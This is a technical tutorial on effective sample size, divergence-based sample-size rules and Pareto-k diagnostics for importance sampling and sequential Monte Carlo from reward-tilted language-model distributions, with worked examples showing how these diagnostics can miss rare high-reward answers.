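# Effective sample size and importance-weight diagnostics for samplers of reward-tilted text

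## Reward-tilted text, importance weights and effective sample size

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Its users often want texts from a somewhat different distribution, one that keeps the model's fluency and range but favours texts that score well on some measure, such as a model of human preferences or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The standard way to define this distribution, called a reward-tilted target, is to multiply each text's probability by a factor that grows with its score. It is easy to compute the tilted probability of a given text up to an unknown constant, but much harder to draw texts from the target. Samplers therefore draw from an easier distribution, called the proposal, and attach a weight to each draw to correct for the mismatch.

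Effective sample size (ESS) summarizes those weights by estimating how many unweighted draws the weighted ones are worth. Practitioners monitor it to see whether a sampler is working well. It takes little compute because it uses only the weights, but for the same reason it can miss many of the sampler's problems.

### The target

Write p0 for the base language model, y for a complete text, r(y) for its reward and β for a positive number called the temperature. The target is

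σ(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(y) exp(r(y)/β), summed over all texts.

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A large β keeps σ close to the base model, and a small β shifts it strongly toward high-reward text. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's relative probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Each prompt has its own target and Z.

Much of the interest in this distribution comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model q to earn a high average reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from p0. The penalty is β times a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q||p0), the average of log(q(y)/p0(y)) over texts drawn from q. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best policy collapses onto the highest-scoring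 text or texts. With the penalty, the best policy is exactly σ. Substituting r(y) = β log(Z σ(y)/p0(y)) into the objective shows why:

average reward under q − β KL(q||p0) = β log Z − β KL(q||σ).

Z does not depend on q, so training can only raise the left side by shrinking KL(q||σ), which reaches zero when q equals σ. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this identity to justify penalised reward as a measure of how close a trained model is to the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same optimum for learned preference rewards and for automatic correctness checks, but cautions that practical training algorithms often optimise surrogates for this objective. A trained model may therefore well remain some distance from σ.

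The divergence in that identity, KL(q||σ), is the reverse KL, which averages log(q/σ) over draws from the proposal q. The forward KL, KL(σ||q), averages log(σ/q) over draws from the target σ. The two can differ sharply when a region has high probability under σ but is almost never sampled from q, because the forward KL weights the region by its probability under σ and the reverse KL by its tiny probability under q.

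Conditioning a model on a property has the same form. Any non-negative function φ(y), called a potential, can replace exp(r(y)/β). If φ is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest, σ is the base model's distribution given the property, and Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base model has the property. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, a dialogue system must never curse, so texts with curses get probability zero and the others keep their relative probabilities. They also distinguish two possible failures. The target may not capture what people want, or the sampler may not match the target. Importance weights are relevant only to the second failure.

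### Why the next token depends on the ending

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it is tempting to tilt each token as it comes. The exact rule for the next token under σ is

σ(next token | prefix) ∝ p0(next token | prefix) × V(prefix + next token),

where V is the average of φ over all the ways in which the base model might finish the text from there. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the target non-causal for this reason, and call V the optimal twist function. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, call the same quantity the expected future potential. Whatever the name, computing it exactly means summing over every continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten remaining tokens already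 allow about 10⁴⁷ of them.

Suppose the base model starts with token A or token B with equal probability. Every continuation of A has potential 2. Nine in ten continuations of B have potential 1 and the rest have potential 41, for an average of 5. The target distribution therefore starts with B with probability 5/7, even though most continuations of B have a lower potential than any continuation of A.

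There is some evidence that scoring only the text so far lowers accuracy. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a sampler that does this with one that also estimates future reward by writing trial continuations. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, with Qwen2.5-7B and the same reward signal, the first solved 78.7% of problems and the second 87.8%. The second sampler also revised duplicated low-reward drafts, so look-ahead may not account for the whole improvement.

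### Importance weights

Importance sampling gives up on drawing from σ directly. It draws N complete texts from a proposal q and gives each the weight

w(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y).

The average weight under q is Σ q(y) w(y), and the q's cancel to leave Z. The mean of the N weights is thus an unbiased estimate of Z. To estimate the average of some quantity h(y) under the target, such as the share of answers that reach a given conclusion, divide each weight by the sum of the weights and take the weighted average:

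estimate = Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) / Σ w(yᵢ).

This is the self-normalised estimate, which can be computed without knowing Z. It is biased at any finite N because it is a ratio of two random quantities, but under the support condition below it converges to the right answer as N grows. Picking one of the N texts with probability proportional to its weight gives a single text instead of an average.

The simplest proposal is the base model. Then p0 cancels, and the weight is exp(r(y)/β). If the proposal matched the target exactly, every weight would equal Z. Real proposals lie between these two cases, and the spread of the weights reflects how far the proposal is from the target. For example, when φ is a yes-or-no property and the proposal is the base model, each weight is either one or zero, and it takes about 1/Z draws on average to get a weight of one.

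The q's cancel only if q gives positive probability to every text to which σ does. If q gives zero probability to a text that has positive probability under σ, the sampler will never produce that text, however many samples it draws. Xefteri and colleagues call this a "false zero".

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Plain importance sampling completes every text before weighting any of them, so it uses most of its compute on texts that were visibly failing early on. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) weights texts as it generates them. It keeps N partial texts, called particles, and gives each a score ψ that estimates V. The score can come from a hand-written rule, a trained network or a process reward model, which scores an unfinished solution step by step. All particles start empty, with weight 1 and ψ = 1. The sampler then repeats three steps.

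1. Extend. Each particle draws its next token from the proposal.
2. Weight. Each particle's weight is multiplied by p0(token | prefix)/q(token | prefix), and by the ratio of the new ψ to the old one. When a text ends, φ takes the place of the new ψ.
3. Resample. If the weights have become too uneven, the sampler draws N particles with replacement from the current N, in proportion to weight, and gives every copy the average weight. High-weight particles tend to multiply and low-weight ones to disappear.

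Without step 3, the intermediate scores cancel from one step to the next, and each finished text ends up with the ordinary importance weight. With step 3, a good ψ directs computation towards promising drafts. A poor ψ wastes computation but leaves the final target unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate of Z remains unbiased whatever the intermediate scores are. However, ψ may be zero only on a prefix from which no completion has positive potential, as McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*. Otherwise the sampler discards drafts that could become texts with positive probability under the target.

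Resampling makes the particles dependent and less varied, because copies share all the text written before they were copied. Most samplers therefore resample only when they have to, and they usually use ESS to decide when.

### Where the ESS formula comes from

The idea behind ESS is a comparison of two variances. Take N draws from the target itself and estimate the average of h. Then do the same with N weighted draws from the proposal. The true effective sample size is

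ESS = N × (variance of the direct estimate) / (variance of the weighted estimate).

If a weighted estimate has four times the variance of a direct estimate from the same number of draws, 100 weighted draws give the same precision as 25 direct ones. Neither variance is known in practice, so Kong proposed an approximation in a 1992 technical report but left out the final steps of the derivation. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) supplies those steps, and the argument is summarized below.

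Let W = σ/q, which is the importance weight divided by Z and averages 1 under q. Let I be the true average of h under σ. Ignore the bias of the self-normalised estimate and linearise the ratio, a standard move called the delta method. Its variance is then approximately the target average of W × (h − I)², divided by N. Next, replace the average of this product with the product of the averages. The second of these is the variance of h under σ, which also appears in the direct estimate and cancels. What remains is N divided by the target average of W. That average equals the average of W² under q, or 1 + Var(W), so

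ESS ≈ N / (1 + Var(W)).

Finally, put sample averages of the weights in place of the unknown ones. The result is the formula in general use, sample ESS:

sample ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = N / (1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

Suppose four draws have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. The weights sum to 8 and their squares sum to 22, so the sample ESS is 64/22, or about 2.91 out of 4. Calculating it from the coefficient of variation gives the same result. The weights have mean 2 and variance 1.5, so their squared coefficient of variation is 1.5/4 = 0.375, and the ESS is 4/1.375, or about 2.91. The ESS would be 4 if the weights were equal and close to 1 if one weight were much larger than the rest.

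### What the derivation assumes

Elvira and colleagues doubt that the ESS formula reasonably approximates the quantity it stands for, and they object to several steps in its derivation. The derivation ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimate, which can be large when N is small, and this makes ESS look better than it should. It uses two delta-method approximations with no guarantee that the neglected terms are small. It assumes that Z = 1 and later drops the assumption for convenience. It also assumes independent draws from a single proposal, but most algorithms that use ESS, including SMC, do not sample that way.

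The second approximation removes h from the formula by dropping a term that measures whether W tends to be large on the same texts for which h is far from its average. Suppose the proposal is the base model, and h is 1 on the highest-reward texts and 0 on all others. If those texts have less than half of the probability under the target, they have both the largest weights and the largest deviations of h from its average, so the formula overstates how well the sampler estimates their share.

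Elvira and colleagues also note that sample ESS always lies between 1 and N, although the true value can fall outside that range. The true value can fall to zero when the variance is infinite, and sample ESS cannot reflect this. Pareto-k, an index of how heavy the upper tail of the weights is, is meant to detect that problem. The true value can also exceed N, since a well-chosen proposal sometimes beats direct sampling for a particular h. Even a perfect proposal guarantees little about rare events. If a certain kind of output makes up one in a million of the target's texts, a thousand exact draws have an ESS of 1,000 and will almost certainly contain no example of it.

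In one experiment, Elvira and colleagues tested the sample ESS formula on a standard normal target, using a proposal with the same width but a shifted mean. The formula overstated the true ESS in every case, and by more as the shift grew. When they widened the proposal instead, it sometimes understated the true ESS, so even a low sample ESS does not prove failure. The shifted case seems closer to reward tilting, where the target often lies where the base model assigns little probability, though a one-dimensional example is weak evidence for that.

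### Sample ESS and population ESS

Some of the trouble lies in the approximations, but there is a separate problem with the sample. As the number of draws grows without limit, sample ESS divided by N approaches a fixed value, the population ESS. Provided that q gives positive probability wherever σ does, this value is

population ESS = 1 / (1 + χ²(σ||q)), where χ²(σ||q) = Σ σ(y)²/q(y) − 1.

The χ² divergence is the variance of W. Since log(1 + χ²) is never smaller than the forward KL, KL(σ||q), a forward KL of 5 limits the population ESS to at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If q assigns zero probability to part of the target, χ² is infinite and the identity fails. Sample ESS divided by N then converges to a value that describes only the part of the target q covers.

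Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that ρ = 1 + χ² determines how many draws are needed. For any h between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most 4ρ/N, so a sample much larger than ρ keeps this error small. They also prove that a sample much smaller than ρ can be too small. If ρ is 10,000 and N is 100, then with probability at least 98% the draws include none of the texts whose W exceeds 5,000, and the estimate assigns those texts no probability. Those texts may hold much of the target probability. Their share is called missing mass, which is target probability in regions that the sampler never reaches or reaches too seldom.

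Sample ESS is not a reliable warning here, although Sanz-Alonso and Wang suggest reading a low value as a sign that the sample estimate of ρ is large compared with N. That estimate is N divided by sample ESS, and sample ESS is never below 1, so the estimate can never exceed N. With 64 draws, the largest possible estimate is 64, whether the true value of ρ is 100 or a billion. The estimate will often be much smaller, because the few texts that make ρ large are missing from the draws.

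Sample ESS contains no information about texts that the sampler did not draw. Changing the reward of a text outside a set of draws from the base model changes the target and Z, and may reduce the population ESS almost to zero. However large the change, the sample ESS for those draws stays exactly the same.

### ESS in current text samplers

Recent samplers mostly use ESS to decide when to resample, which is a more modest use than certifying that the particles cover the target. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) samples from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power. This is a reward-tilted target with the text's own log-probability as the reward and β = 1/3. The sampler runs 64 particles, checks ESS every 64 tokens and resamples when it is below half the particle count. On the MATH500 mathematics benchmark with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, switching resampling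 off lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while raising the threshold to the full particle count lowered it by 1.0. The exact threshold therefore seems to matter less than whether the sampler resamples at all.

GenLM Control, the software library that McCurdy and colleagues use, also resamples by default when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles. Their task was to make small models use a chosen grammatical construction when talking to language learners. With the base model as proposal, increasing the number of particles from one to eight raised a half-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58% to 98%. They kept only the top-weighted text from each run, so the result shows that SMC finds a good sentence, but not whether the particles represent the target. Xefteri and colleagues instead resample below a quarter. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026)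 makes the fraction an explicit setting and checks it at the boundaries between blocks of tokens.

Resampling when ESS falls below a threshold resets ESS to its maximum, even if most of the new particles are copies of one another. The earlier weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give an ESS of 2.91, which is above the threshold of 2, so the sampler continues without resampling. Suppose the next step multiplies the first weight by four. The weights become 16, 2, 1 and 1, ESS falls to 1.53, and the sampler resamples. The first particle holds 80% of the weight, so with independent draws there is a 41% chance that all four new particles are copies of it. The new particles have equal weights, so ESS is 4, its maximum. Elvira and colleagues call this a paradox, and it is easy to find in full-scale samplers. Azizi and colleagues report that after resampling, their 64 particles typically descend from only about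 14 distinct ones, even though ESS is then 64. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), which monitors ESS in diffusion language models, is about preserving lineages, the groups of particles that share an initial ancestor.

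## A high-reward answer that the base model almost never writes

A small example with an exact solution shows how often sample ESS can be perfect while half of the target is missing.

Suppose that a prompt has two types of answer and that the base model is the proposal. It writes answers of type A with probability 0.0001, and each of them has weight 10,000. All other answers have weight 1. Type A might be an unusual proof strategy that the model hardly ever tries and the reward model rates highly. A weight ratio of 10,000 is not far-fetched, since at β = 0.1 a reward advantage of 0.92 produces it. The normalising constant is

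Z = 0.0001 × 10,000 + 0.9999 × 1 = 1.9999.

Type A contributes 1 of that 1.9999, so it holds half of the target.

A sample of 1,000 answers has no type A answers with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905. Every weight is then 1, the weight variance is 0, and the sample ESS is 1,000, its maximum. If the sample has exactly one type A answer, the weights sum to 10,999 and their squares sum to 100,000,999, so the ESS is about 1.2.

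The population ESS per draw is Z² divided by the average squared weight, or about 0.0004, so a thousand draws are equivalent to about 0.4 direct draws from the target. Sample ESS cannot fall below 1, so it is too high in every run of this length. It is about three times too high if the high-reward answer appears once and 2,500 times too high if it never appears.

### Why more draws can lower ESS

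The table gives some possible outcomes for runs of different lengths. The correct share of A is 0.50 and the correct Z is 2.0.

| Draws | Type A answers drawn | Chance of this outcome | Sample ESS | Estimated share of A | Estimated Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.905 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.090 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 10,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.368 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
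| 10,000 | 2 | 0.184 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 400 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

If extending a run from 1,000 draws to 10,000 produces the first A, ESS falls from 1,000 to 4, while the estimated share of A rises from 0 to the correct value. The estimate is correct partly by luck, because a second A would have pushed it to 0.67. The problem was present from the start, but the low ESS that signals it appears only after the sampler has begun to correct it.

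With a million draws, ESS is accurate. The estimated share of A has a standard error of about 0.025, the same as for 400 direct draws from the target. So the approximations behind the formula don't explain the high ESS of the shorter runs.

The estimate of Z is unbiased at every run length, but that is little help to someone with a single run. With 1,000 draws per run, the estimate is 1.0 in nine runs out of ten and averages about 11.5 in the rest.

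*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes low ESS as a symptom of malfunction and warns that high ESS does not imply good behaviour. This advice is sound for a single run but can mislead a user who compares runs. Of ten runs with 1,000 draws each, about one will contain an A. That run will have the worst ESS, and a user who discards it for that reason loses the only evidence that A exists.

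Outside language modelling, too, ESS can fail to show that a sampler has missed part of its target, so *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) pairs it with a comparison against a reference set of samples. That comparison can reveal a gap only where the reference set has samples.

The weights don't reveal this failure because ordinary answers also have positive weight. If the target were instead the base model conditioned on the answer being type A, all other answers would have weight 0. A run without an A would then have only zero weights, so the failure would be obvious.

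### Rare answers in real models

Some evidence suggests that a model can produce correct answers that are missing from one batch of samples. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) drew 128 answers to each of a set of problems and kept the problems with no correct answer. Another 128 draws per problem solved about 19% of them. A re-estimate using 1,280 draws per problem gave about 19.5%, so the result was not peculiar to one batch.

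Probabilities as low as the one in the worked example also occur in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using 500 samples to estimate probabilities of harmful outputs on the order of 10⁻⁴. The samples came from a version of the model with activations steered to make harmful outputs more likely. For an output with probability 0.0001, 500 draws from the original model would contain no such output 95% of the time. A better proposal can therefore greatly reduce the number of draws needed, though a trained proposal can also leave out part of the target.

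Without a better proposal than the base model, there may be no way to avoid a long wait for the rare response. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of samples that a broad class of training algorithms needs to reach a reward-tilted target. The bound grows with a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the base model gives less probability to the responses the target favors. In the hard case used in the proof, an algorithm can either search the model's parameters by brute force or keep drawing from the base model until the rare response appears.

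### The exp(KL) rule

A natural question is how many draws would be enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give the best-known answer, which is roughly exp(KL(σ||q)). Write L for KL(σ||q), W for σ/q as before, and Y for a text drawn from the target, so that L is the average of log W(Y). With n = exp(L + t) draws, they prove that the average error in the estimate of Z, as a fraction of Z, is at most

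e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log W(Y) > L + t/2).

The proof splits the target at W = exp(L + t/2). Below the split, no weight is very large, so the sampling error there is at most e^(−t/4). Above it, the proof counts all of the target's probability as error. A similar bound holds for the self-normalised estimate.

Conversely, they prove that with only exp(L − t) draws, the estimate of Z probably falls short, provided that log W(Y) is seldom far below L. Both results thus require log W(Y) to usually be close to its average. If its typical fluctuation is s, the required sample size is between exp(L − O(s)) and exp(L + O(s)), where O(s) means a modest multiple of s.

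When the base model is the proposal, log W(y) is r(y)/β − log Z, so whether the condition holds depends on how much the reward varies across the target. A yes-or-no property satisfies it exactly, because every text with the property has W = 1/Z. In that case exp(L) is also 1/Z, which is the average number of draws needed to get the first success. A reward that sums many small contributions over a long text should also come close to satisfying the condition.

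Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the additive case with binomial distributions. The proposal is Binomial(100, 0.5), the number of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin. The target is Binomial(100, 0.7), which is the proposal tilted by a reward so that each head multiplies the weight by 7/3. By their formulas, L is about 8.2, so the rule gives about 3,700 draws. A calculation from the variance of the weights gives 2.8 million draws, but Chatterjee and Diaconis consider sizes calculated this way often unnecessarily large.

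The smaller figure is too optimistic here, though. In 3,700 draws from the fair coin, there is an 86% chance that none has 70 or more heads, yet such results hold 55% of the target's probability. The theorem allows for this, because log W(Y) has a standard deviation of 3.9, and one standard deviation in the exponent changes the sample size by a factor of almost 50. The rule gives the logarithm of the sample size more precisely, in relative terms, as the number of flips grows. With 10,000 flips the standard deviation would be only about 5% of L, but L would be over 800 and the required sample would be far too large to draw.

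### Why the rule gives 50 draws in the worked example

In the two-type example, W is about 5,000 for type A and 0.5 for everything else. Under the target, log W(Y) is therefore 8.52 half of the time and −0.69 the other half. Its average is 3.91, so exp(KL) is about 50. But no answer has a log weight near 3.91, and type A appears on average once in 10,000 draws from the base model, so 50 draws have a 99.5% chance of containing no A.

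The full theorem still holds. The problem comes from using exp(L) alone and dropping the concentration condition. The second term of the bound stays at 2√0.5, or about 1.41, until the cut reaches the weight of type A at about 500,000 draws, where the bound on the relative error drops to 0.10.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the rule with an exact condition. Over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to 1 if and only if W(Y)/n converges to zero in probability. This means that nearly all of the target must lie on texts whose W is tiny compared with n, the number of draws. In the worked example, half of the target has W = 5,000, so n must be far above 5,000.

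They explain that the gap arises because exp(KL) depends only on the average of log(W(Y)/n), while convergence depends on its whole distribution. With 1,000 draws, the average in the worked example is −3.0, which looks safe, but the value for type A is +1.6.

Multiplying the rule's sample size by a safety factor doesn't fix the problem either. Let type A have probability ε and weight 1/ε, so that it holds about half of the target for any small ε. Then exp(KL) is about 1/(2√ε), but the first A takes 1/ε draws on average. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the rule gives 5,000 draws, while the first A takes an average of 100 million. Taking 100 times as many draws as the rule gives would still leave a 99.5% chance of missing A. Beh and colleagues prove a version that needs no concentration condition, but it requires log n to be much larger than the KL, which is stronger than requiring n to be much larger than exp(KL).

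Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about language models in *The Coverage Principle*, where they define a coverage profile. For a reward-tilted target, this is the share of σ on which W is at least N. In the worked example, it stays at one half for every N from 1 to 5,000 and then drops to zero, which no single average can show. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage also predicted better than KL whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. Measuring the profile directly requires draws from the target, which a sampler's user doesn't have.

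### Bounds from KL and from χ²

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives necessary sample sizes from several divergences between the target and the proposal. The KL divergence between N normalised weights and equal weights is at most log N, and the χ² divergence is at most N − 1. If the target is further from the proposal than these limits, N draws cannot represent the difference. With fewer draws than the necessary sample size, there is at least a 50% chance of a significant error in either the total weight or the estimate of one particular quantity. These results cover weights with a known Z, while Sanz-Alonso and Wang treat the self-normalised case.

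The bounds can differ widely. For a standard normal proposal and a target shifted by 3.5, Sanz-Alonso reports a minimum of 217 draws using the KL divergence and about 10,000 using χ². The minimum is only 4 using total variation and 11 using Hellinger distance, two other measures of how much distributions differ.

Even the χ² figure seems too low. Here χ² is exactly exp(3.5²) − 1, or about 209,000, which makes the minimum about 170,000. Sanz-Alonso estimated χ² from 10⁸ simulated draws. If those draws came from the proposal, as seems likely, they almost certainly missed the region around 7 that contributes most to χ², because a standard normal exceeds 7 only about once in a trillion draws. So an estimate of how many draws importance sampling needs can fail for the same reason importance sampling does.

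The next table applies these results to the worked example, with both of Sanz-Alonso's error tolerances set to 0.1, as in that paper.

| Criterion | Draws | Chance of no type A |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary size from KL (Sanz-Alonso) | 29 | 0.997 |
| exp(KL) | 50 | 0.995 |
| Necessary size from χ² (Sanz-Alonso) | 2,070 | 0.81 |
| 1 + χ² | 2,500 | 0.78 |
| One type A answer expected | 10,000 | 0.37 |
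| 95% chance of at least one | 30,000 | 0.05 |
| Root-mean-square error at most 0.1, guaranteed (Sanz-Alonso and Wang) | 1,000,000 | effectively 0 |

The χ² bound is much closer to the number of draws needed because it averages W, so the texts with W = 5,000 dominate it. The KL bound averages log W, which reduces their influence. Even so, 2,500 draws will usually miss type A, so meeting the χ² bound does not guarantee success.

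The two divergences sometimes agree. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) study rare events in physical systems with weak random noise and find that KL and the coefficient of variation give the same growth rates for the sample size. Their analysis assumes that the event has a single most likely way of happening, whereas the target in the worked example has two separate parts.

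Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, bound the number of draws needed to pick one whose distribution is within δ of the target, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than δ. Up to logarithmic factors, exp(KL/δ) draws are enough, and so are χ²/δ draws. For the worked example with δ = 0.1, the first expression is about 10¹⁷ and the second is 25,000. The KL bound is larger because it has to hold for every pair of distributions with the same KL divergence, including some that need many more draws than this pair.

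### Estimated variance as a stopping test

Since the true divergences are unknown, practitioners often estimate the variance of their result from the draws and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This size depends only on ε, so it is the same for every target, every proposal and every quantity whose mean square under the target is at most 1. Some problems need far more draws than that, and practitioners who use this test on them will probably stop too early.

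For ε = 0.1, the theorem's upper limit on that sample size is about 2.14 × 10³⁰³, and the probability of passing the test is then only guaranteed to be at least 60%. The limit is so large because the proof uses about 1,000 successive doublings of W. Since W averages 1 under the proposal, it cannot have much probability at every scale, so somewhere in those doublings there is a range in which large values are rare enough for a sample of matching size to miss them. A limit this large doesn't help predict when the test will fail in practice. Chatterjee and Diaconis call their proof conceptual and do not know whether the limit can be improved.

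In the worked example the test fails almost immediately, because the estimated variance is zero after two draws of weight 1 and still zero after 1,000. The coin example is less extreme. Chatterjee and Diaconis plotted the estimated standard deviation for up to a million draws, and it stayed fairly small even though the estimate, judged by its actual error, had not converged. There is a 75% chance that a million fair-coin draws include no result with 75 or more heads, although such results hold 16% of the target's probability.

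The theorem does not strictly cover ESS. It concerns the variance estimated with a known Z, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they have no proof for self-normalised versions. But an example is enough to show that ESS can fail in this way. For any number of draws, one can make type A so rare that the sampler will almost certainly miss it, and raise its weight so that it still has half of the target probability.

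Changing the ESS formula does not help either. For problems where χ² is infinite, Sanz-Alonso suggests an ESS based on KL, which is N divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. In the worked example, this ESS is 1,000 when the sample contains no A and about 2.5 when it contains one.

### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check, based on the largest weight's share of the sum of all the weights in a sample of n draws. They call the average of this share over repeated samples qₙ, and suggest treating n as large enough if qₙ is below a threshold such as 0.01. Their reasoning is that when n is too small and the concentration condition holds, a few weights make up most of the sum, so the largest one has a substantial share. They also prove that qₙ must become small whenever the estimate of Z converges,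 though the bound is too weak for practical use.

In the coin example, qₙ correctly showed that small samples had not converged, and it was much more stable than the estimated standard deviation. The weights in this example rise gradually with the number of heads, so even a sample that misses most of the target contains a few unusually large weights.

The worked example has no such intermediate weights, but an exact value of qₙ would still give the right answer. It never drops below about 0.02 in small samples, and it falls below 0.01 only at around 500,000 draws. However, qₙ is hard to estimate. In nine out of ten runs of 1,000 draws, the largest weight has a share of just 0.001. Averaging over 500 runs, the number Chatterjee and Diaconis used for each n in the coin example, would reveal the problem. But those runs contain 500,000 draws and about 50 answers of type A, enough to estimate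 A's share of the target fairly well without any check.

For a rarer answer, even the exact value of qₙ is misleading. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, the proposal chooses uniformly among N outcomes, and the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of them. With N = 10,000, this is almost exactly the worked example. With N = 1,000,000 and 1,000 draws, qₙ is about 0.002, well below the threshold, yet the sample has a 99.9% chance of missing the outcome that holds over half of the target's probability.

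They do prove that the check works for a class of large systems, which includes many reward-tilted targets, provided the system has no first-order phase transition between the proposal's temperature and the target's. At such a transition, a slight change in temperature makes the average reward jump. The two-type example behaves much like a system at that point. Lowering 1/β by a fifth cuts A's share of the target from 50% to 14%, and raising it by a fifth increases the share to 86%.

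### What a sample without type A can rule out

If none of 1,000 draws has a weight above 1, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that answers with such weights have a total probability below about 0.003, but cannot tell how far below. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample mean that is almost always zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

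An upper limit on the reward turns this into a limit on the missing mass. If no weight can exceed 10,000, the unseen answers could add up to 0.003 × 10,000 = 30 to Z, compared with about 1 from the answers in the sample. They could then hold up to 97% of the target, even though sample ESS is at its maximum. Lowering that bound to 10% would take about 270,000 draws, all without an A. If the reward has no upper limit, no number of such draws is enough.

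## Rewards with a long upper tail and the Pareto-k check

In the rare type A example, the weights jump from 1 to 10,000, so a run that misses type A contains no hint of it. With many rewards, the weights rise more gradually. A run of 1,000 texts might contain about 40 weights above 5, four or five above 15 and a largest weight of 40. How quickly the weights become rarer as they get larger suggests how often a longer run would produce a weight of 400.

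The Pareto-k check measures that rate. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) use it in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* to warn about unreliable estimates and to repair the weights. They call the repair Pareto smoothing.

### How the check works

The check relies on a result from extreme-value theory. For most textbook distributions, the values above a high cutoff u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which

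P(w > x, given w > u) = (1 + k(x − u)/s)^(−1/k).

Here s sets the scale and k sets the shape. If k is positive, the probability falls roughly like x^(−1/k), so a larger k means a heavier tail. If k is zero, it falls exponentially, and if k is negative, the weights have an upper limit. Given N weights, the procedure has five steps.

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of N/5 and 3√N, rounded down. This gives 94 weights for 1,000 draws and 12 for 64 particles.
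2. Set u to the largest of the remaining weights, and fit k and s to the M weights above it.
3. Replace those M weights, in order, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The z-th smallest becomes u + (s/k) × [(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1].
4. Lower any new weight that exceeds the largest original weight to that value.
5. Give a warning if k is too large for the number of draws.

Step 3 matters because the largest weight varies so much between runs. Suppose the weights follow an exact Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and k = 0.5. In one out of twenty runs of 1,000 draws, the largest weight exceeds 140. If the fit is accurate, smoothing replaces that weight with about 45. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

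A fit to 12 weights is very noisy. In an earlier version of the paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) therefore pull the fitted k towards 0.5, giving 0.5 as much influence as ten tail weights. With 64 particles, this changes a raw fit of 1 to 0.77, so the reported k depends heavily on the adjustment.

### Where the thresholds come from

A tail with shape k has a finite m-th moment only if k is below 1/m, so the mean is finite only if k is below 1 and the variance only if k is below 1/2. The 2017 version also singles out k = 1/3, below which the third moment is finite and the error approaches a normal distribution faster.

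The threshold is 0.5 because the importance weights have finite variance only when k is below it. In that range, the error of an importance-sampling estimate shrinks like 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. When k is between 0.5 and 1, the error shrinks more slowly, like N^(k−1), and at k = 0.7 halving it takes about ten times as many draws.

Smoothing keeps the variance finite even when k is above 0.5, so Vehtari and colleagues consider that threshold too strict. They prefer 0.7, based partly on theory and partly on simulations. At around this value the bias of the smoothed estimate overtakes its random error. A standard error calculated from the weights is then too small, because it does not include the bias. The number of draws required also starts to grow very fast. Their rule of thumb for the minimum is

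N = 10^(1/(1−k)),

which gives 100 draws at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 10 billion at 0.9. They call the 10 in this formula an ad hoc choice supported by experiments.

Solving the formula for k gives a threshold of 1 − 1/log₁₀N, where N is the sample size. The threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 100,000, but only about 0.45 for the 64 particles of a typical text sampler. With 100,000 draws, the estimate may be accurate at k = 0.8, but its standard error is still unreliable, so the software uses a threshold of 0.7 for its warnings whenever there are more than 2,000 draws.

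### Exponential rewards and the temperature

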